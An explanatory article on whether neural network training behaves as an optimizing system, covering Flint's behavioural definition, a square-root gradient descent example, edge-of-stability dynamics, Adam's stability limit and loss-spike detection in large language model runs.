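# How neural network training responds to disturbance, and whether it is an optimizing system

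## What would training have to do to count as an optimizing system?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of thousands of times. Image classifiers, speech recognizers and the language models behind chatbots are all trained with some version of this procedure.

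Most long training runs are disturbed at some point. The error can jump without warning, or a machine can fail and force the run to resume from a saved copy. Researchers also disturb networks on purpose, by adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them, to see what happens. Often the error comes back down and training continues much as before. But some runs diverge, and others produce a network that performs as well as the expected one but is clearly different from it.

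Computer scientists call the training program an optimization algorithm because of the problem they wrote it to solve. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes defining an optimizing system by its behaviour instead, as one that tends to move from a broad set of states to a small target set and still does so when something disturbs it. Whether training fits that definition is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what we take the target to be.

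### The training loop

Researchers call the measure of error the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models, the largest of which has 379 billion weights and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A network that gave every token in that vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4, the natural logarithm of 250,624. The model's loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase of training.

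To lower the loss, the program computes its gradient: a list of slopes, one for each weight, which together point in the direction of steepest rise. It then steps the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, t is the step number, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. In the K2 run, η rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps and stayed there.

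Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through all the data at every step. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the usual alternative, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which shuffles the examples, splits them into small random subsets called mini-batches, and uses the loss on one mini-batch in place of the full loss at each step. Mini-batches are small only relative to the full dataset. One K2 batch held 33.5 million tokens, and the run took 210,000 steps in its first phase and 240,000 in its second. No batch is a perfect sample of the whole, so each gradient is only an estimate, and the weights fluctuate as training lowers the loss. This mini-batch noise is part of normal training, whereas a perturbation is a change from outside the normal updates or an internal fault that disrupts the run.

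Most large runs use a more elaborate update than the one above. The optimizer called Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Apart from a correction in the first steps, it then moves each weight by −η mₜ/(√vₜ + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The K2 Team used AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95, so the two averages cover roughly the last ten and twenty steps, respectively.

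These averages make up the optimizer state. Two runs with the same weights but different averages take different steps, so the weights alone don't determine what a run will do next. For this reason, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, users who want to resume a run should save the optimizer state along with the weights. This saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is a restart, and resuming from an earlier one is a rollback.

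Between the two phases of the K2 run, the engineers kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state, changed the mix of data, and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps of the new phase and fell to 1.01 by step 50,000. The K2 Team pointed out that the two phases' loss levels can't be compared directly because the phases used different data. So although the fall looks like recovery from a disturbance to three things at once, it is hard to say what, if anything, the run recovered.

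### A definition by behaviour

Flint's definition involves two sets of states. The target set contains the states where the system ends up, and the basin of attraction contains all the states from which it moves there. The target set has to be much smaller than the basin. A capped bottle of water doesn't meet this requirement. Its molecules stay inside, but they started there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

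A tree counts as an optimizing system. If you cut off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still grows to its full size, and if you cut it at the base, a new trunk sprouts. The target set contains every fully grown shape the tree might take, which is a great many arrangements but a tiny fraction of those possible for the same atoms. Moving billiard balls don't qualify. They also come to rest, but moving one of them a few inches changes where they stop, and they don't tend toward any small set of resting positions. A satellite doesn't qualify either, although its motion isn't chaotic in this way. If you push it, it stays in its new orbit, and the effect of the push neither grows nor disappears.

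Each of these has a counterpart in training. A run that behaved like the satellite would continue after a disturbance with its loss permanently a little higher. The tree and the billiard table are harder to tell apart, since in both a nudge changes where the system ends. The tree is an optimizing system because we can name the target set before the nudge, and the outcomes then fall inside it. So if two runs end with different weights after a tiny disturbance, that doesn't show whether training is an optimizing system until we have specified what the two runs should have in common.

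Flint also offers three measures for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is how many directions the system can be disturbed in, and how far in each, without losing its tendency to move toward the target set. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual. It can cope if someone shifts the vase, but a few wrong bits in its memory may stop it from working. A tree has no such division. Retargetability is how easily a small change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers can make it move the vase to another corner of the room, but no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll anywhere except to the bottom.

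Training looks more like the robot than the tree. The weights are what is optimized, and the code, the data and the learning rate make up most of the engine. The optimizer state belongs partly to both, because each step rewrites it along with the weights, but it also affects how the weights change. Training is also easy to retarget. Changing the minus sign in the update rule to a plus makes the loss go up, and changing the labels on the training images makes the same code produce a classifier for some other distinction.

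One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a computer running gradient descent. The system is the whole physical machine, so the basin consists of the states in which a working computer is running the algorithm. But the example assumes that the objective is "globally convex". A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) explains for non-specialists that a straight line between any two of its minima passes only through solutions that are at least as good. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is a standard example. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, shows that with enough sufficiently varied data, the least-squares loss has exactly one minimizer. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

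Ye describes neural network training as a large non-convex problem, so the guarantee that Flint relied on does not apply. How much this matters in practice is disputed. According to *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), several proofs show that when a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data, and under certain further assumptions, every local minimum is also a global one. The same paper cites work showing that some problems of practical interest do have poor local minima. In the MIT lecture *Where Training Goes and Its Stability*, Beneventano gave a small example with 20 hidden units, in which gradient descent on the full data stopped in a bad minimum while SGD got past it to a good one. Beneventano argued that gradient methods were designed for convex functions, and that where they go in a neural network is a question for the theory of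 dynamical systems: which basins exist, whether the end states are stable, and how both change with the settings.

The definition doesn't require convexity, since Flint counts a ball in a valley with several low points as an optimizing system. Without convexity, though, the basin is not guaranteed to be the whole space, so one has to find its edge.

### The square root of two

In one very small case the edge is easy to compute. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)², a quantity that is zero when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. Its gradient is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts from some estimate x, subtracts 0.001 times the gradient, and repeats until the gradient is smaller than a hundred-millionth. Written out, each step is

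x → x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The experiment is to interrupt the running program with a debugger and overwrite x. In most software this would be disastrous. Here, if the new value is 5, the next estimates are 4.54 and 4.20, and the program continues down to 1.414, the same answer it would have given anyway, only later. Close to the root, each step removes 1.6 percent of the remaining error.

If the estimate is overwritten with 20, the bracket becomes negative, so the next value is −11.84, then −5.30, and the program settles at −1.414. This value minimizes (x² − 2)², since −√2 also squares to 2, but it is the wrong answer for a program meant to print the square root of two. Whether the program has recovered depends on whether the target set is {√2} or {√2, −√2}, and the code doesn't specify which.

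With a first guess of 23, the estimates run −25.5, 40.5, −225, then about 45,000, and the program soon exceeds the largest number the computer can represent. The boundary is where a step turns x into exactly −x, which happens when 1.008 − 0.004x² = −1. This gives x² = 502, or x of about ±22.4, and any first guess farther from 0 diverges. The essay's claim that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever" is therefore too broad. The basin also excludes exactly 0, halfway between the roots, where the gradient is zero and the program stops with 0 as its answer.

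Just inside the rim, the program always reaches a root, but which root it reaches is about as predictable as the billiard table. An overwritten value between about 15.9 and 21.0 leads to −√2. Between 21.0 and 22.1, the sign flips twice and the program ends at +√2, so 20.9 and 21.1 have opposite outcomes. Above 22.1, the outcomes keep alternating in narrower and narrower bands up to 22.4.

Changes to the engine work differently from these changes to the estimate. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the rim in to about ±7.2, so overwriting the estimate with 20, which was harmless before, now makes it diverge. Above a step size of 0.125, the estimate can no longer settle even at the root. This threshold is a special case of the limit at which plain gradient descent becomes locally unstable. Changing the 2 in the gradient to a 3 makes the program find the square root of three, just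 as robustly. (Changing the 2 in the line that computes the objective has no effect, because the program never uses the result.) The program therefore shows both duality and retargetability in about eight lines of code.

### What to ask of an experiment

No one can draw such a map for a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to disturb actual training runs and observe what happens. To relate a result to Flint's definition, we need to know what the disturbance changed, how large it was, which outcomes count as the target, and who or what made the correction.

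A disturbance can change the weights, through added noise, deleted connections or a hardware fault. It can also change the optimizer state, for example when a restart loses the running averages, or settings such as the learning rate, batch size or numerical precision. It can alter the data, through a corrupt batch or a new mixture, or replace the objective. Disturbing the weights changes the thing being optimized, like moving the vase, while most of the other disturbances change the process doing the optimizing, like interfering with the robot. A system may well recover from the first kind but fail under the second.

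The size of a disturbance has to be measured in some unit. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured it relative to the scale of the network's random starting weights, and went as low as changing a single weight. Their procedure is a good model for such experiments. They trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, added noise to one, and then trained both on the same batches in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed. Any difference at the end must therefore have come from the disturbance rather than from minibatch noise.

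The target could be defined in several ways, some much stricter than others. Requiring identical weights is too strict, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. The number of such orderings grows factorially with the layer's width (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025), so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800.

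A looser target is the same connected region of low loss. The standard check is the loss barrier. Take the two trained networks θ and θ′, move in a straight line from one to the other, and record the largest rise of the loss above the straight-line average of its values at the two ends:

barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

A barrier near zero suggests that the networks lie in one basin. Kwok and colleagues computed the barrier both directly and after reordering the units of one network to match the other. Reordering may make a near-zero barrier much easier to get. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that after reordering, even networks from independent runs can show almost no barrier. It suggests that the whole landscape may be a single connected basin if networks that differ only in the order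 of their units are treated as the same.

Then there is behaviour. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, used a measure called churn, the share of inputs on which two networks make different predictions. Last and loosest comes low loss, with no further condition. The square-root program, small as it is, separates most of these:

| Candidate target | How to check it | Result after overwriting x with 20 |
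|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Distance between the two sets of weights | Missed: −1.414 in place of 1.414 |
| The same connected low-loss region | Loss barrier near zero | Missed: the barrier is 4, at x = 0 |
| The same region after reordering units | Barrier after realignment | Reached, with a change of sign as the realignment |
| The same behaviour | Share of inputs with different outputs | Reached if only x² matters, missed if x does |
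| Low loss only | Loss below a level fixed beforehand | Reached: the objective is practically zero |

The loosest target is also the easiest to abuse. For the large K2 model, a threshold anywhere near 12.4 would count an untrained network as a success, which is the same problem as with the capped bottle. The target also has to be chosen before seeing where runs end up. Ly and Gong, following the usual practice in dynamical systems theory, treat divergence as an attractor at infinity, so in the mathematical sense even a run that blows up is approaching an attractor. For large runs, the target also needs a time limit. The K2 model trained at its peak learning rate to the end of both phases, and its engineers stopped when they had used the planned data, with no sign that the weights had settled at a minimum. Flint allows for this by suggesting that one might define an optimizing system by its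 tendency up to some time T.

The update rule, a monitoring program or engineers can correct a disturbance during training. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models trained on biological sequences, molecular structures and text, describes several loss spikes that the update rule reversed within a few steps, without any intervention. In the *K2-Horizon* run, a monitoring program relaunched training from a checkpoint when the loss became abnormal, and engineers intervened when that was not enough. The K2 Team distinguished in principle between automatic restarts and deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code. But it counted restarts and rollbacks by how far each one rewound the run, regardless of what triggered it, so the totals do not show how much of the correcting the monitor did and how much the engineers did.

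Flint also describes a robot placed beside the ball in the valley, with the job of getting the ball to the bottom. Together they will overcome barriers that would have stopped the ball alone, though they also have many more parts that can break. Similarly, a training algorithm together with its monitor and engineers may be a very robust optimizing system, even where the algorithm alone is a fragile one. A successful rollback is therefore evidence about the larger system, and it would be a mistake to credit it to gradient descent.

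The best evidence that training is an optimizing system would be runs that start from many different points, take large disturbances of several kinds, and still reach, by their own updates, a target the experimenters named beforehand. Each disturbed run must be compared with an otherwise identical run without the disturbance, because loss falls during training anyway. A disturbed run can return to its old loss and still be well behind where it would have been. If it stays behind, it resembles a satellite that doesn't return to its orbit after a push.

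Evidence against calling training an optimizing system would be divergence after small disturbances at ordinary settings, lasting damage to the loss, or end states so scattered that they share nothing anyone could have specified in advance. If two runs separate and finish at different weights with equal loss, that counts against the label only if the target is a particular solution rather than low loss. New behaviour learned from new data is evidence of retargetability, not a failure of robustness. A single diverged run refutes nothing, because the definition requires only a tendency and every basin has an edge. The test is how far away that edge is compared with the size of the disturbances that real runs meet. The square-root program stays in its basin as long as nobody overwrites its estimate with 23, whereas a network that one unlucky mini-batch could push out of its basin would qualify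 only in the weakest sense.

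## Why does gradient descent keep working when its steps are almost too large?

The square-root program cannot settle at its answer if its step size is above 0.125. Neural network training has a similar limit, and training at an ordinary learning rate often moves up to it without intervention and stays there. Training usually avoids the divergence that the textbook calculation predicts at this point, because the instability changes the conditions that produced it.

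### The limit on the step size

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is shaped like a parabola in every direction. Suppose that its curvature in one direction (the second derivative) is λ, and that the weights are a distance x from the bottom. The slope there is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

When ηλ is below 1, the displacement shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. Above 2, each step ends farther away, so the next step is larger. With ηλ at 2.2, a displacement grows sixfold in ten steps. The weights can therefore settle only where λ is below 2/η.

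The curvature of (x² − 2)² is 12x² − 8, which is 16 at both roots, so the step-size limit there is 2/16, or 0.125. At the program's step size of 0.001, each step multiplies the error by about 0.984, which is why each step removed 1.6 percent of it.

The loss has different curvatures in different directions. Its Hessian, the table of all its second derivatives, has a set of perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with its own curvature (eigenvalue). On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts on each of these directions separately, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the step size η for the whole run. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss whose two curvatures are 20 and 1, so that the limit on η is 0.1. The weights converged with η at 0.09. When η was 0.11, they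 diverged in the steep direction while still converging in the shallow one.

### Sharpness climbs to the limit

The conventional advice was to keep the step size η below 2 divided by the sharpness, and preferably at half that value. Cohen and colleagues gave the first systematic evidence that neural network training doesn't stay within this limit. Others had seen parts of the pattern, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of it in 2020 from runs with mini-batches. Cohen and colleagues instead used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the exact gradient over all the training data at every step. Almost nobody trains networks this way, but it rules out sampling noise as the cause of any fluctuation.

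In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. With η at 0.01, the limit, 2/η, was 200. The sharpness rose until it reached this value, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. Once it had passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each time, as the formula predicts. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. It came down again, although the formula predicts that the swings should have kept growing. For the rest of the run the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods, and the sharpness stayed at 2/η or just above it. They named this regime the edge of stability.

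They found it in eleven small architectures with two loss functions, in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and in three standard image classifiers. To test whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped when it reached the new limit of 300.

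Training can stay below the limit, but only very slowly. In one of the image classifiers, a VGG network, sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 when the steps were small enough never to overshoot. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. Training the same network at a learning rate of η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

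Progressive sharpening is common but not universal. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. They also found that the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training with the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same networks with ten optimizers over a very wide range of learning rates. At the lowest rates, the sharpness fell below its starting value and stayed there. The choice of optimizer determined where the sharpness settled near the edge, but it made almost no difference away from the edge once they adjusted for the optimizer's overall scaling.

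### How the run corrects itself

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so a step that is too large for it stays too large. A network's loss is more sharply curved in some places than in others, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that the swings caused by too large a step push the weights towards flatter places.

Let x now be the displacement along the steepest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a first approximation, each step gives

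x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how quickly the sharpness changes from place to place.

If x starts close to zero, the second equation adds ηα to y at every step, so the sharpness climbs steadily. When it passes the limit, y becomes positive, and the first equation makes x change sign and grow in size at every step. Once the size of x exceeds √(2α/β), the bracket in the second equation turns negative and the sharpness falls until y is negative. The swings in x then shrink, which makes the bracket positive again, and the sharpness resumes its climb.

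The term βx²/2 comes from the third derivative of the loss. On a parabola, the gradients at the two ends of a swing are equal and opposite, so they cancel over two steps. If the curvature varies along the valley, they don't quite cancel, and on average they leave a remainder of x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness. Since gradient descent steps against the gradient, the weights drift towards flatter regions.

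These equations can take the form of the predator-prey model from ecology, with the swings as the predators and the sharpness as the prey. In the idealized version, the two rise and fall in cycles that repeat forever. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles faded after a few rounds. The swings then stayed nearly constant in size, and the sharpness stayed at the limit.

The sharpness overshoots the limit further if the swings are tiny when it gets there, because they need many steps to grow and the sharpness keeps rising in the meantime. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the same feedback with three differential equations, and proposes keeping the swings from becoming too small to soften the loss spikes at the start of the regime. A little jitter in the weights may therefore make a run smoother.

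Averaged over the swings, the run behaves as though it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this averaged path, and the swings add short-term ups and downs. Damian and colleagues tested their predictions on small image networks and a two-layer transformer, and the predicted loss and sharpness closely followed the measured values. Their proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes progressive sharpening and only one unstable direction. In real runs, several directions reach the limit one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

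### An escape along a valley

A model with two weights is small enough to work through such a correction by hand. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1, so its minima form a curved valley through points such as (½, 2), (1, 1) and (2, ½), with a mirror image where both weights are negative. The curvature across the valley floor is w₁² + w₂², which has its lowest value, 2, at (1, 1) and rises in both directions along the valley. With η = 0.95, the limit 2/η is about 2.105, so gradient descent can settle only on the short stretch of the valley floor between roughly (0.85, 1.18) and (1.18, 0.85).

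If we start at (1.5, 0.7), just off the floor, the loss is only 0.00125. But the curvature of the floor there is about 2.66, so the weights overshoot it by more each time:

| Step | w₁w₂ | Loss | Curvature of the valley floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.001 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.032 | 2.61 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.203 | 2.29 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.066 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.004 | 2.05 |

At step 7 the loss is about 160 times its starting value. But the swings also move the weights along the valley. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂², the imbalance between the weights, by exactly 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)². For swings of this size the multiplier is between 0 and 1, so the imbalance shrinks, and larger swings shrink it more. The valley floor gets flatter as the weights become more equal. By step 9 its curvature is just below the limit, and from then on the swings die down. The weights end near (1.11, 0.90).

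An escape of this kind is called a catapult. Cohen and colleagues report that Lewkowycz and colleagues found catapults in 2020 in real networks whose sharpness started above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of very small catapults. The two-weight example has only one catapult because the gradient on the valley floor is zero, so nothing raises the sharpness again.

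The square-root program cannot move to a flatter minimum, because both its minima have a curvature of 16. With a step size of 0.13, slightly over the limit, an estimate that starts near the root ends up alternating between about 1.255 and 1.532 instead of settling at the root. The other example can reach a flatter minimum because its second weight turns an isolated solution into a line of solutions with different curvatures. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026), large networks typically have connected sets of minima because they too have more weights than they need.

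This escape doesn't always work. If η is above 1, even the flattest point of the valley is too steep. Litman showed that in two-layer linear networks, of which the two-weight loss is the smallest example, gradient descent starts to alternate permanently between two points at this kind of threshold. The escape can also fail when η is below 1, depending on the starting point. From (3, 0.4), where the loss is only 0.02, a run with η = 0.95 diverges, and the product of the weights passes 700 within three steps.

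### Which curvature sits at the limit?

Self-stabilization explains why a run stays near the edge once it has arrived. Litman also tried to explain why it should arrive there at all, using an exact formula for how a single step d changes the loss:

change in loss = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

Here r is an average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Because the loss has a lowest possible value, it can fall only by a limited total amount. So if the loss stays bounded while a run keeps taking steps of appreciable size, the average of r, weighted by the squared length of the steps, has to approach 2/η. A run need not reach the edge if its steps shrink toward zero first, as they do when η is small enough for it to converge smoothly. The argument is also about the curvature along the run's steps, which may be lower than the sharpness.

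Measurements suggest that it matters whether one uses the sharpness or the curvature along the actual update. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network with thirteen full-batch optimizers and found that the sharpness settled at anywhere from 0.79 to 21.07 times the predicted limit. The highest figure came from AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam. Even with plain gradient descent, the ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 and rose with the learning rate. The curvature along the update gave much more consistent results. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found something similar in a small transformer, where several curvatures were 5 to 14 percent above 2/η while the curvature along the step equalled 2/η. A sharpness above the limit therefore does not prove that a run is about to diverge.

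### Mini-batches shift the edge

Practical training uses mini-batches, and the picture becomes less tidy. Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at any fixed value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilization equations to explain this. Noise in the gradient keeps adding to the swings. For the swings to keep a constant average size, the curvature must shrink them by as much as the noise enlarges them, which requires a sharpness slightly below the limit. The gap they derived is

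ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the noise along the steepest direction. This variance is roughly proportional to one over the batch size, so halving the batch should double the gap if α and β stay the same. With the full batch there is no noise and no gap. As in the full-batch theory, the result assumes a single unstable direction.

Liao and colleagues identify a different quantity as the one that reaches 2/η under SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano call it Batch Sharpness, which is the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that sharpness is measured this way because each step uses a slightly different loss, and full-batch sharpness ignores these differences. It also warns that noise can make the loss oscillate even when the run is far from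 a stability limit, so a jagged loss curve is weak evidence that the run is at the edge of stability.

Researchers disagree about whether language models train at the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models of up to 1.7 billion weights and estimated how far they could raise the learning rate at various checkpoints before training became unstable. With large batches, they could raise it almost no further, so those runs were at the edge. They had more room to raise it when batches were well below the critical size (roughly, the size beyond which larger batches stop saving many steps).

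Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, concluded instead that most language model training occurs at the edge, whatever the batch size. They trained a 150-million-weight model with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences. At several checkpoints they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, froze Adam's scaling of the steps, and continued training with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by factors from a quarter to four. They found the familiar edge with large batches, but with small and medium ones they found what they call a stochastic edge, where noise dominates and reducing the batch size can be enough to make training diverge.

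Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Cai and colleagues varying only the learning rate, which couldn't separate instability due to noise from instability due to overshooting. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because by Meterez and colleagues' own account, a run at the stochastic edge should also be sensitive to a higher learning rate, which Cai and colleagues' small-batch runs tolerated. The two groups also used different approximations of the loss. And Meterez and colleagues had to leave out the most extreme 1 percent of sequences, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single outsized spike. Their test locates the edge of a simplified process that lacks some of the feedback in real training.

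### Adam's limit

Adam uses v, its running average of squared gradients, to rescale the step for each weight, so what matters for stability is the curvature after this rescaling, known as the preconditioned sharpness. The other running average, m, raises the limit. Suppose that v is constant and that the gradient along the steepest direction changes sign at every step. Successive gradients then mostly cancel in m, which ends up at (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of their size. With β₁ = 0.9 this is one nineteenth, so the curvature can be nineteen times higher before the swings start to grow:

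(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38/η

Another group led by Cohen showed in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) that full-batch Adam brings the preconditioned sharpness to about this value and keeps it there. The raw sharpness is not constrained in this way and can keep rising (*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, 2026).

The 38/η limit assumes that v is constant. In a real run, v changes with the gradients, which gives Adam a second way to correct itself. Fong and Yang (2026) describe this feedback in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*. Larger swings produce larger gradients, which increase v and shorten the steps. When the swings fade, v decays and the steps lengthen until the weights are back at the edge. Plain gradient descent can recover only by reaching flatter ground, but Adam can also recover by shortening its steps, so the feedback works even on a parabola.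 The correction can come late because v is a running average. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links loss spikes to moments when the preconditioned curvature exceeds its limit.

Fong and Yang proved their result for simple quadratic losses, and for general losses only without momentum. Even on a quadratic, they found special starting states from which the swings shrink although the curvature is above the limit. Their experiments covered more cases, up to the language model GPT-2 medium. Whenever Adam was at the edge, the curvature along the rescaled gradient stayed close to the limit, even in runs where the preconditioned sharpness was far above it. This agrees with what Lee and Lee found for other optimizers. Successive gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, and averaging the weights over time smoothed the loss and often lowered it, as expected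 if the weights were swinging across a valley.

Adam's behaviour on quadratics may also explain an apparent contradiction. Cohen and colleagues argued that a quadratic approximation can't describe the edge of stability, because gradient descent would quickly diverge on it. Yet Meterez and colleagues found that in the last fifth of training, a quadratic approximation predicted the fall in their language model's loss to within 10 percent, over stretches of 5 to 10 percent of the run. In that experiment, unlike in their stability test, Adam kept updating v, and the learning rate was also falling.

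Nobody has yet established the limit for Adam with mini-batches. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that in an image classifier trained with batches of 1,000, the preconditioned sharpness late in training was 0.16 to 0.27 times the full-batch limit of 38/η. It was still proportional to 1/η, as it would be at an edge. So we can't assume that the full-batch limit holds for a run like the K2 Team's.

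### Instability or self-correction?

Over a few steps, a run at the edge of stability is unstable. A small displacement along the steepest direction grows, so the weights do not return to any particular point. If the target set were the nearest minimum, this would count against calling training an optimizing system.

Over a few hundred steps, however, the swings trigger their own correction through the update rule, without a monitoring program or an engineer, and the loss keeps falling. If the target is low loss, this is good evidence of self-correction. The strongest part of that evidence is that Damian and colleagues' predictions match the measured course of real, though small, training runs.

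The run itself produces this instability, though, so its recovery is little evidence of how it would respond to noise in the weights or a corrupt batch. The correction also takes time to act. Damian and colleagues note that if the learning rate starts far too high, the weights may diverge before the sharpness has come down, which could be why engineers usually raise the learning rate gradually. Cai and colleagues found that very high peak learning rates took language models well past the edge of stability and left them with a higher final loss.

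The learning rate also affects which solution a run reaches. In the two-weight example, lowering η from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the limit to 4. A run starting from (1.5, 0.7) then settles close to where it started, near (1.49, 0.67), instead of moving to (1.11, 0.90). Both end points have zero loss and the same product.

Training at the edge can also affect which examples a real network learns well. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split each run in two when it reached the edge. One copy kept its learning rate, and the other continued at half that rate, which took it off the edge for a time. The copy at the edge made faster progress on images with wrong labels and on images that the researchers had altered to be highly unusual. The other copy did better on typical images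 and on those near the boundary between the classes. When the researchers altered the unusual images in random directions instead of a shared one, the advantage on them largely disappeared, which suggests that these images had benefited from jointly pulling the weights along the steepest direction. The effect recurred in other architectures and with other optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

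## Do large training runs recover from loss spikes by themselves?

Large runs often recover by themselves if the spike is short. But training a model with hundreds of billions of weights is expensive, so engineers rarely wait for a long spike to pass. They go back to a checkpoint instead, and nobody learns whether the run would have recovered. As a result, there is plenty of evidence about how large runs respond to small disturbances, but much less about serious ones.

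### Recognizing a spike

The loss varies from batch to batch anyway, so a detector has to compare each rise with the usual fluctuations. The K2 Team used the same score in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, and in *K2-Horizon*. If yₜ is the loss at step t, the score is

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 MADₜ)

Here mₜ is the median loss over a trailing window of 1 percent of the run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. MADₜ, which measures the usual fluctuation, is the median over the same window of the distance between each loss and the rolling median at that step. For normally distributed noise, multiplying MADₜ by 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation. The score uses medians because a large spike would inflate an ordinary mean and standard deviation, which would lower the spike's own score.

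A step counts as a spike if z is above 5. Normally distributed noise would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, which is more steps than any of the K2 runs had. An episode starts at the first step above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

In the largest K2-Horizon model, one small spike raised the loss for a single step from 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. A typical fluctuation at that point was about 0.012, so a rise of 0.06 would have counted as a spike. The monitoring program that relaunched the run reacted only to much larger disturbances. Every 30 minutes it checked the last 35 minutes of losses, and it intervened if it found ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. Such fixed limits suit only one range of losses. In the second phase the ordinary loss never averaged much below 0.98, so the engineers would have had to raise the limits.

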